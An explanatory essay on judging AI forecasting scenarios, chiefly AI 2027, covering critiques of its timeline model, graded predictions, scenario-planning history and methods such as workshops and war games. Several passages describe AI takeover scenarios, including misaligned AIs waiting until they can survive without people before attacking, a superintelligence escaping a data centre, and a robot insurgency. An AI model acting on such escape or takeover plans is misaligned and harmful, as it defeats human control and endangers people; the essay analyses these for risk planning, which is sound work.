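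In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym examined the computer model behind the scenario's dates. The model extrapolates the "time horizon" of AIs, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80 percent, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters gave about 40 percent of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years. It would do so on the same date even if the AI could at first manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond.

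The physicist also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both curves fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The same review found that a graph on the AI 2027 website looked like the model's forecast but had not come from it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic a $500 bounty and promised to correct several mistakes. They still maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged others to build a better model. A year later the AI Futures team conceded some of the critic's points. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job, and disagreement about how sharply the curve bends leads to vastly different predictions. The team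 now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland recalls that the AI 2027 model predicted superhuman coders in December 2028, while his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

Most critics of AI 2027 argued about how fast AI would advance. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, instead asked why only one side in the story becomes more powerful. He notes that the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, yet in the same scenario medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029.

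He discusses the bioweapon in the most detail. He estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He expects defenders to gain in computer security too, because developers could use the same bug-finding AI as attackers and repair their code before releasing it. He proposes giving each person a loyal AI, only slightly less capable than the hostile one, to check what they read and protect them from being persuaded to give up. A good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the AI from trying, so humans would not have to win outright.

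The plot of AI 2027 is a partial answer to Buterin's criticism. Its AIs don't attack until 2030, when they already run almost everything. Lifland told AXRP that they are in no rush and wait until they are nearly certain they can survive without people. By then the Chinese AI has joined the American one, so humans have no independent AI left to defend them. Buterin recognizes that the defences he proposes would fail if the hostile AI controlled local security everywhere. His criticism therefore applies best earlier in the story, when governments let the AI gain that control, and he thinks they could still choose otherwise. He also accepts that some of his countermeasures would be hard to deploy on a short timeline.

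### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

A scenario is harder to grade than a set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if she gives each of a hundred events an 80 percent chance, about 80 of them should occur. A scenario usually doesn't give probabilities for its parts, and its author knows that some parts will be wrong. Graders therefore check which claims came true and measure how far events are ahead of or behind the story.

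Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has had the longest test. He wrote it in August 2021. In its 2022 chapter, companies turn large language models into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to the AI 2027 website, he also predicted chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out its intermediate steps), training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports.

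Some of the story's dates were too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The story's biggest error was its political prediction that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would help divide the internet into separate ideological territories, since nothing on that scale has happened.

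The piece is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, seriously, though not as good as it first appears. Many people wrote about the future of AI in those years, and readers remember the account that came closest. The piece was also right mostly about technology and investment, whereas AI 2027 depends much more on how governments react, which the earlier piece predicted worst.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

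Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared how fast each measure moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. A score of 100 percent means events are on schedule, and 50 percent means they are moving at half the speed. The overall score was about 65 percent.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
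|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories and averaging those gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so they raised the second average. The team preferred the lower figure because it thought computing power was less informative than what the AIs could do.

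AI 2027's SWE-bench forecast was a clear miss. The best score was 72 percent when the scenario came out, so the forecast implied a gain of 13 points by mid-2025. The actual gain was 2.5 points. Time horizons are harder to judge because the published graph was faulty. METR's 80 percent horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. The first comparison is the right test of the model, but someone who had relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress than occurred.

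AI also sped up AI research less than AI 2027 predicted. A randomized trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source developers slower. AI Futures Project did not know this when it wrote the scenario, and now thinks its starting estimate was too high. In a comment on the grading, it says the high estimate "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh, since AI did become more helpful during the year.

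The team judged that most of its descriptions of 2025 had been accurate. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users, as in the story, while coding agents became popular. Marcus had thought that agents like the story's Agent-1 would probably remain demos for years, but by September 2025, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was bringing in more than $500 million a year. He was closer to right about research, since AIs were helping much more with coding than with the other parts of AI research.

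If AI kept to 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of that increase may come from changes in what the team counted. The team dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done badly and the late-2025 figures for computing power. It also began to estimate separately how much public and internal models speed up research. Comparing the two estimates therefore doesn't reliably show whether AI progress sped up between them.

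An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The team calculates that one would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo estimates early 2028 at 60 percent.

In its update, the team calls the early-2026 chapter, on automated coding, "very on-point" but the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss". By mid-2026 in the story, China has merged its AI projects under state direction and made computing power a priority. The team thinks it would have heard if this had happened. The leading company in AI 2027 is also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic deserves that rating, because neither is yet secure against AI agents. AI 2027 was more accurate about the gap between the US and China. The story put it at six months, and the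 team now estimates it at about four.

The essay from MIRI disagreed with the scenario on several of these points in 2025. Its author expected the American companies to stay close together, doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" and nationalize its industry in 2026, and predicted worse security than the scenario did. All three objections, which concern institutions, look right so far. On these points, a reader who attacked the scenario detail by detail, as Yudkowsky recommends, was more accurate than the scenario.

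### Who does the grading

The AI Futures team publishes a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions and results, and it has reported plenty of failures, but it also decides what counts as a success. Its biggest error in the August update was on how much the public cares about AI. The survey it had chosen showed no progress, and the team wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seems much more salient than a year ago. That may be true, but a forecaster who can change the measure after seeing the result is more likely to look accurate.

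Vague wording also helps people who grade their own predictions. The team counted the story's claim that companies update their models "frequently" as correct. One reader of the AI Futures Project post had taken the word to mean daily or weekly training and gave the prediction a B or B minus. The same reader asked which company was supposed to be up to two months ahead, since different companies now led in different areas.

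Outside assessments have problems of their own. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* replied that OSWorld, a test of how well AI uses a computer, probably has serious grading faults. A commenter on another outside assessment, on the blog Second Thoughts, cited a score of 80 percent for revenue. One of the graders answered that the figure averaged revenue with company valuations. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, while valuations had been growing at 44 percent of the scenario's pace but were now about on trend.

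AI 2027's accuracy is easier to judge alongside other forecasts. In a survey at the start of 2025, forecasters expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports that forecasters overshot, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 made more aggressive benchmark predictions. Like these forecasters, AI 2027 overestimated benchmark progress, but it did not underestimate revenue.

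Numerical forecasts without a story can also fail. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a review of an earlier and much drier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the rate was nearer 200 percent. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction threw off the whole estimate.

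More of AI 2027 will soon be testable. In its scenario, by the end of 2026 the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and AI speeds up progress on algorithms by a factor of 1.9. But the AI Futures Project expects that even then it will be hard to say with confidence whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

The claims about misalignment may take even longer to check. Another reader of the LessWrong copy objected that benchmark scores and revenue are graded rigorously, but that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the statement that a model is aligned. The two endings of AI 2027 share every event until the autumn of 2027, so the predictions graded so far cannot show whether the ending in which everybody dies is more accurate than the one in which they live.

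## The case for judging scenarios by the decisions they improve

An official who has to set a budget this year can't wait until 2028 to learn how accurate AI 2027 was. Scenario planners, who help companies and governments prepare for uncertain futures, think she doesn't have to, because a scenario is useful if it changes how people prepare, even if it is unlikely. Similarly, a hospital can practise evacuating its wards without predicting a fire, and the drill isn't a failure if there is no fire.

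*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses a common division of scenarios into three kinds. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a target. Planners mostly write explorative scenarios. By their standard, a scenario that grips or frightens an official has still failed if she never checks her plans against it.

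### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s. The best-known early author was Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962), which MacKay (2012) lists among the roots of scenario planning, Kahn described how a nuclear war might start through accident, miscalculation, deliberate attack or provocation by a third country. Nobody had fought such a war, so he had no record to extrapolate from, and he thought that officials who refused to imagine one would plan for it badly. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. For example, an official who reads about a false radar alarm can ask who would have to confirm it and how many minutes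 they would have.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. He was an economist and, according to Harvard Business Review (2013), a former magazine editor who concentrated on telling plausible stories about the world Shell would have to operate in. His first attempts failed, according to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). In 1970 his French team built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. These scenarios led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. A later set of four for Shell's top managers was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but the managers could not use it.

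Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing country would want and found that no country had both huge reserves and a use for much more income. Saudi Arabia, for example, could pump far more oil but would gain little by turning it into money that inflation would erode. The producers would therefore limit supply, and prices would rise. In September 1972 the team presented one family of scenarios in which this happened, and another for managers who expected growth to continue as before.

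One scenario in the second family needed three "miracles". Shell would have to find large reserves in every oil province, although its own explorers gave each province only a 30 percent chance. The producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, against their own interests. And there could be no wars or accidents, because no spare capacity would be left. With just three independent provinces, the chance of the first miracle alone is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent. The scenario was useful because it was so improbable, since managers had to spell out what their usual assumptions required and found that they could not believe it.

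Even so, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that he should have tried to change each manager's "microcosm", his word for a mental model of the world, instead of trying to produce a good document. In 1973, before the Arab oil embargo began that October, he therefore told each part of the company what it stood to lose. He told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry would grow slowly from then on. He also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

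Wack's second article opens with a futurist who had presented six scenarios to him. Wack called them beautifully written but "impenetrable", because managers would not know what to do with them. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), which discusses Wack's articles, reproduces a passage that says scenarios serve to anticipate risks and to discover options that a company didn't know it had. The passage describes discovering options as more important in the long run.

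Wack's team at Shell was right about the most important fact, that the price of oil would rise, although its 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975. That makes Shell an awkward example for scenario planners, who often cite it to show that scenarios need not predict anything. By 1973 the team regarded the rise as certain and was unsure only of its date, its size and how others would react. If oil had stayed cheap, changing managers' minds could have cost Shell a lot of money. Wack also admits that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still doubted him.

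### The standard procedure, with a small example

Most planners now use a version of the method that Wack's French team tried first, which builds four stories from two uncertainties. They add a step in which participants test their plans against every story. Suppose a ministry in a medium-sized country wants to protect its citizens from people who use AI to plan attacks.

The first step is to agree on a focal question, which should name a decision and a period. The ministry asks how it should spend its security budget for AI over the next five years. It has three proposals:

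- a team that tests AI models before companies release them;
- a rule that firms selling synthetic DNA must check orders for dangerous sequences;
- a large agency to inspect data centres and stop unsafe training.

Next, the participants list the driving forces, such as the supply of chips, rivalry between the United States and China, public opinion and the cost of laboratory equipment. They separate what they can take as given from what is uncertain. Wack compared the givens to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, whose water will certainly reach the cities downstream within days.

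They then choose the two uncertainties that matter most to the decision. The ministry picks two from a list that the Centre for Future Generations compiled for its AI scenarios. One is whether AI agents speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The other is whether anyone can download the weights of a very powerful model (the numbers that make it work). The two should be fairly independent, or some of the four combinations of outcomes will make no sense.

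The fourth step is to write a story for each combination. In the slow and closed future, a few companies sell steadily better models and can cut off a customer who misuses them. In the slow and open future, someone removes the safeguards from a published model and shares the result. In the fast and closed future, one company's private models surpass anything the ministry has tested within months. In the fast and open future, a model that capable is on thousands of private computers before the ministry has met to discuss it.

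Finally, the ministry tests each proposal in all four futures. *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) compares this to putting a strategy in a wind tunnel. The ratings below are only illustrative.

| Proposal | Slow, closed | Slow, open | Fast, closed | Fast, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Useful | Weak, since users can remove safeguards | Useful if the team keeps up | Weak |
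| DNA screening | Some use | Useful | Useful | Vital |
| Inspection agency | Mostly idle | Mostly idle | Vital | Too late for published models |

DNA screening helps in every future, so the ministry can adopt it without deciding which future is likely. The inspection agency would be vital in one future and mostly idle in two others, so the ministry could pass the law now, hire a few inspectors and expand the agency if AI research begins to accelerate. The ministry may not have thought of this middle option before the exercise.

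Neither of the exercise's two uncertainties concerns whether the AI systems themselves are misaligned, so the ministry has prepared for human attackers but not for a loss of control. The Centre for Future Generations thought two axes were too few for its own scenarios, so it used nine yes-or-no drivers. These give 512 combinations, and its team had to use judgement to discard most of them.

### What makes a set of scenarios good

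Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, list the criteria that planners usually apply. Four concern the individual scenario and one concerns the set:

- **Plausibility:** the scenario could happen.
- **Internal consistency:** its parts fit together. An embargo by a group of countries that no longer cooperate would fail this test.
- **Relevance:** it bears on the decision at hand, so a scenario that is relevant to a ministry may be useless to a hospital.
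- **Challenge:** it contradicts something the organisation takes for granted.
- **Diversity:** the scenarios differ in structure and are not milder and harsher versions of the same story.

Judged as a planning set, AI 2027 does well on challenge and poorly on diversity, since its two endings share most of their story.

A scenario that challenges people is likely to strike them as implausible. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for the growth of private and foreign space programmes. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), many of the centre's leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their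 own, which kept the centre in its traditional role. In 2020 a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts to the space station.

The rejected scenarios may still have been useful. In one, the centre linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners, and leaders gradually adopted that idea in the years after the retreat. But the account comes from a study led by a NASA insider, and nobody can say what the centre would have done without the scenarios.

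### Plausible or probable

The NASA leaders' mistake shows why planners need more than a feeling that a scenario could happen. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, propose that a scenario is plausible when there is enough evidence that it could occur. The evidence might be that something similar has happened before or is happening elsewhere, or that someone has shown it is technically possible. A critic can then dispute the evidence for a particular element of the scenario. For a story of AI takeover, there is good evidence that an AI can break into computers but much less that it could run an economy without people.

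Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, are less satisfied with plausibility as a standard. They compare it with probability, which some planners prefer, and find problems with both. People find a future plausible or probable partly because it resembles what they already expect, so either standard can exclude the uncomfortable scenarios that an organisation most needs to consider. Ramírez and Selin want planners to pay more attention to discomfort and to what participants don't know.

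Good writing can also make a scenario seem more plausible. Kieslich and colleagues report that decision-makers trust scenarios with a plausible story and compelling characters. A planner who asks an audience whether a scenario seems plausible may therefore be measuring how well it is written.

The main argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that people would then plan only for the most likely one. Planners also doubt that anyone has a basis for the numbers. Others reply that if experts don't give probabilities, users will supply their own. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this argument in 2001 about emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published without probabilities. He feared that politicians would guess the odds with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had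 helped write them, answered that human choices determine future emissions and that no experiment can be repeated to find the odds.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A detailed story has a tiny probability, and nobody needs to know what it is. But the four futures in the ministry's example are broad categories that cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. An official can reasonably ask how likely each one is.

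She may also need only a rough probability. Suppose a measure costs €10 million and would prevent a loss of €1 billion in one of the four futures and do nothing in the other three. It is worth buying if that future has a probability above 1 percent. She doesn't have to decide between 5 and 20 percent, because the measure is worth buying either way.

This method becomes less helpful as the possible loss grows. If the loss is human extinction, the threshold falls almost to zero, and any plausible story could justify almost any expense. Different stories could also justify opposite policies, such as stopping AI research and speeding it up to get ahead of a hostile country. An official choosing between them needs at least a rough idea of which story is more likely.

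### Two cases from climate research

Climate scientists have argued about these questions for longer than AI researchers have, and with much better data. In *Storylines*, Shepherd and colleagues (2018) defend describing risk through storylines, which they define as physically self-consistent accounts of how past events unfolded or how future events could plausibly unfold. They try to understand what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, without estimating in advance how likely the storyline is.

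Averages can hide the risk. If half of the climate models show a region becoming wetter and half show it becoming drier, the average shows almost no change, which may be a result that no model produces. A water company learns more from one wet storyline and one dry one than from the average. In 2017 Giuseppe Zappa and Theodore Shepherd built four storylines for European winters from two uncertainties: the warming of the upper air over the tropics and the strength of the winds around the pole. They arrived at the same two-by-two design as the business planners, but used physics to constrain each combination.

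Shepherd and colleagues also recommend starting from a weak point and working backwards. An engineer can ask how much rain would overwhelm a dam, and then what weather could bring that much. Storylines are also easier to grasp, because people tend to think about risk in terms of events. Their main limitation is that they give conditional answers. A storyline can show how much more rain a particular storm would drop in a warmer world, but not how often such storms will come. An engineer comparing two dams on a limited budget needs to know both.

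The other case concerns a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5. Researchers chose it as the highest of four pathways for use in climate models, and gave none of the four a probability. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists, journalists and policymakers had wrongly presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. RCP8.5 assumed that coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100, which would take more coal than some estimates of the amount that can be mined. It led to almost 5 degrees of warming, whereas Hausfather and Peters expected around 3 degrees under existing policies.

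The pathway's makers were partly to blame for the confusion, because in 2011 they described it as a conservative kind of business as usual. The confusion matters because people use a baseline to calculate what a policy achieves. A policy that limits warming to 2 degrees seems to prevent 3 degrees of warming if the baseline is 5 degrees, but only 1 degree if the baseline is 3. Hausfather and Peters also worried that an exaggerated baseline makes limiting warming look hopeless.

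Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They calculated that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the real total, and that it also best matched expected emissions to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that two errors had cancelled out, since real emissions from fossil fuels were lower than in the pathway and those from land use were higher. This seriously weakens the case for extending the match into the future, because the pathway's later emissions come mostly from coal.

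Another defence is that a stress test should be severe. Thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could also raise atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond what human emissions alone would produce. Hausfather and Peters accept that researchers can study RCP8.5 as a worst case, provided they call it one. In 2021 the IPCC similarly considered such high emissions unlikely but did not rule out the resulting concentrations.

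RCP8.5 is therefore a reasonable choice for an engineer deciding how high a sea wall may have to be, and a poor one for an economist estimating the benefits of a carbon tax. The planners are right that a scenario can be useful without being likely. But they can't leave out probability altogether, because when nobody said how likely RCP8.5 was, many readers took it for a forecast.

Companies can also make the opposite mistake of choosing futures that are too mild. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most companies said little about their assumptions or how the scenarios had informed their strategy, and only some could point to a change in investment, business model or risk management. The researchers called much of this work "box-ticking" and warned that companies could pick the futures that suited them.

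### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The evidence that scenarios improve decisions usually consists of success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated global market led the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops, but adds that research on the method's effect on executives' judgement is "almost nonexistent". *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such stories extremely weak as science, because they show neither the method's limits nor how it works, and recommends studying failures. Failures seem to be common, since strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios find it hard to base effective decisions on them.

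Experiments give somewhat better evidence. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same option is described as a gain or a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. People who have worked through an elaborate exercise may feel that they decided well even if they didn't.

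Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts making real recommendations. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert judged the proposed investments at the start, again after working through one assigned scenario, and again after seeing how the investments had fared in all the scenarios.

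At an ocean port, experts changed 71 percent of their judgements about investments after using a single scenario. When they changed their minds, they became more favourable 63 percent of the time towards investments their group had found useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69 percent of the time towards those it had found wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only about 37 percent of their judgements.

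Phadnis and colleagues assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's opinion of a port or railway depended partly on which scenario she received. An official who reads only AI 2027 may likewise come to favour whatever would have helped in that future, which should worry anyone who gives officials a single scenario.

Showing the experts all the scenarios did not change their overall confidence. At the port, it averaged 81 percent both before and after the workshop. But seeing the scenarios did lead experts to favor somewhat more flexible strategies. In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed the agency to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent. The share for one of the more flexible strategies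 rose from 12 to 23 percent.

These results have several weaknesses. There was no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire identified the more flexible strategies, which may have hinted at the answer. And the statistical test for the change in strategies treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it looks.

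*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) comes closer to measuring success. In this laboratory study, people played a business game in which the strategy that worked at first later stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. Leaders of successful organisations, such as those at the Johnson Space Center, may therefore benefit least.

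Scenario work can also introduce biases. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes experiments in which managers, executives and students were shown real but one-sided views of the business environment before writing scenarios. This could dramatically change what they wrote. A workshop on AI that opens with a talk about extinction will probably produce different scenarios from one that opens with a talk about cures for cancer.

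None of this shows that scenarios lead to better decisions outside a game. Phadnis and colleagues showed that experts changed their minds, but not that they were right to. Nobody will know for decades whether the flexible strategies were better, and Phadnis and colleagues argue that even then the outcome would be hard to interpret, because so much besides the decision affects it. The workshops also took place only once, whereas Shell used scenarios continually, and the experts did not have to answer for their advice. Another study found faster growth and higher profits at companies using scenarios, but could not rule out that stronger companies were more likely to use them.

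For catastrophic risks the gap is wider, because an organisation may never learn whether its preparations would have worked. Researchers also know little about how much the writing matters. The transport experts received a narrative, charts and a video, then spent hours in discussion, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the story. Coons (2019), in *Crafting the "Myths of the Future"*, found that research on scenario planning offered scenario writers hardly any specific guidance.

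## How AI risk researchers build and check scenarios

A planner at Shell could ask geologists how much oil a province was likely to hold, but people who write scenarios about AI can't look up how a company behaves once its AIs are better than its staff. They have had to find other ways to judge a scenario. Some invite critics to attack a draft or have a group act it out. Others grade the experiments behind a scenario or ask an insurer what the disaster in it would cost.

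### Revising until nobody objects

For its 2021 vignettes, AI Impacts had participants draft a future history, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the criticism subsided. A critic might ask why the US government does nothing at a certain point in the plot, or how twenty countries came to trust one another's promises. The writer then had to find an answer or change the plot.

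AI Impacts did not try to choose its scenarios in an unbiased way. It hoped that enough stories would cover the range of possible futures, and that recurring themes would deserve closer study. But a theme can also recur because the writers all read the same blogs. The rule of stopping once criticism subsides has a similar weakness. Critics may stop objecting because the story has become realistic, but also because they are tired or because the writer has replaced a disputed claim with a vague one.

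Kokotajlo, who worked at AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI, described the workshops in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. He recalled that participants understood the task very differently. Some, like him, started from the present and gave dates. Others invented a character and described an ordinary day in her life in the 2030s, including a conversation with her AI husband. Stories like this contain much less that a critic can dispute than scenarios with dates do.

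Daniel Kokotajlo thinks he began *What 2026 Looks Like* at one of these workshops, and guesses he then spent about two months on it, half-time. Going year by year led him to questions he would not otherwise have asked. For example, once millions of people were talking to chatbots, they would ask about the chatbots' feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give dull answers and that customers would then demand more personality.

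After publishing AI 2027, the team behind it held a contest for rival scenarios. It drew about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered very weak. He said he judges scenarios by their plausibility, which he called "a matter of judgment". He marked down one entry in which life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of a data centre, and another in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance, though he said either might happen. A judge with different views on the speed of takeoff or the Pope's influence could have scored them differently.

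Kokotajlo also described a check that needs no judge. Two people who disagree each write a dated scenario, even just a page long, and look for the first point where the two diverge. They then know what they disagree about and when they will be able to tell who was right. His team has run sessions in which everyone writes for three hours and then pins the scenarios to a wall, ordered from the fastest future to the slowest.

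*Slopworld 2035* (2025) is a scenario by the physicist who writes as titotal and who criticised AI 2027's timeline model in detail. It begins with the decline of a small architecture firm and ends in nuclear war. Its AIs are less capable than people, and the disaster comes from hype, greed and misplaced trust in them. Titotal states at the start that the story is not a forecast and probably won't happen. A second part lists the present-day trends behind the story, with sources so that readers can check them, and a third discusses how likely the scenario is. The sources show that these trends exist but not that they will continue until 2035, so the extrapolation still rests on titotal's judgement.

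### Acting the story out

Someone writing a scenario alone has to work out every character's best move and can easily leave the villains or the regulators idle. Role-play gives each part to a different person. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that the project's exercises are useful because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the resulting story is roughly "in equilibrium", meaning that no character has missed an obviously better move.

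Intelligence Rising is the longest-running exercise of this kind. It started in 2018 as a free-form discussion of scenarios and became a tabletop game with firmer rules in 2019. Players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. After reviewing the 43 games they had overseen in four years, facilitators reported that races between the players were destabilizing, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

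In a scenario game, players check each other's moves by exploiting foolish ones, and facilitators decide whether the rules allow a move. Neither check tests whether the rules are realistic. If the rules make it easy to steal a rival's model, security will look decisive in game after game, however hard such theft is in reality. The players also don't know how a president would behave in the same position.

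Games are more useful for finding new ideas. While the AI 2027 team was writing, the players in one of its games had their AIs design a reliable lie detector for humans. Each government could then test the other's leaders every day to check whether they were breaking a treaty, which made previously hopeless treaties possible. The president also began testing his own officials for loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that game. The game could not show whether such a device is possible, but the team judged that it probably was.

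The RAND Corporation, where Herman Kahn wrote about nuclear war, has run a series of exercises on the "day after" the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at intellectual work in general. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on the exercise about a robot insurgency.

### Sets of scenarios for officials

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) submitted its five scenarios, which lead to ten endings, to an independent group of experts for structured feedback. According to CFG's *The future of AI*, the team chose the scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also because they were varied and would provoke thought. The experts could help with the realism of each story, but whether the set provokes thought depends on the officials who use it.

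*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), also has five scenarios, which combine six uncertainties in different ways. It leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can add the policy they want to test and see what changes. This makes it easier to isolate the policy's effect but makes the stories less realistic, because a government is unlikely to do nothing for years while AI disrupts the country. The scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each. Officials therefore can't assign them probabilities that add up to 100 percent, which they could do with the four futures in the ministry's exercise.

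An earlier edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, included research on what the public thought of the scenarios. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos made public opinion the main check. They had GPT-4 write pairs of short scenarios about harm from AI in the media, with one scenario in each pair set without the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and the other with them. They then asked 234 people to rate the scenarios for severity, plausibility, the scale of the harm and its effect on vulnerable groups. The raters thought the rules would reduce harm to workers and to people's well-being, but would do little for social cohesion or security.

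This method can produce and test far more stories than a workshop can. But it measures what people think of a policy's effects after reading GPT-4's description of those effects. If GPT-4 writes more convincingly about jobs than about security, the policy will seem to work better for jobs.

### Writing the future a policy is supposed to bring

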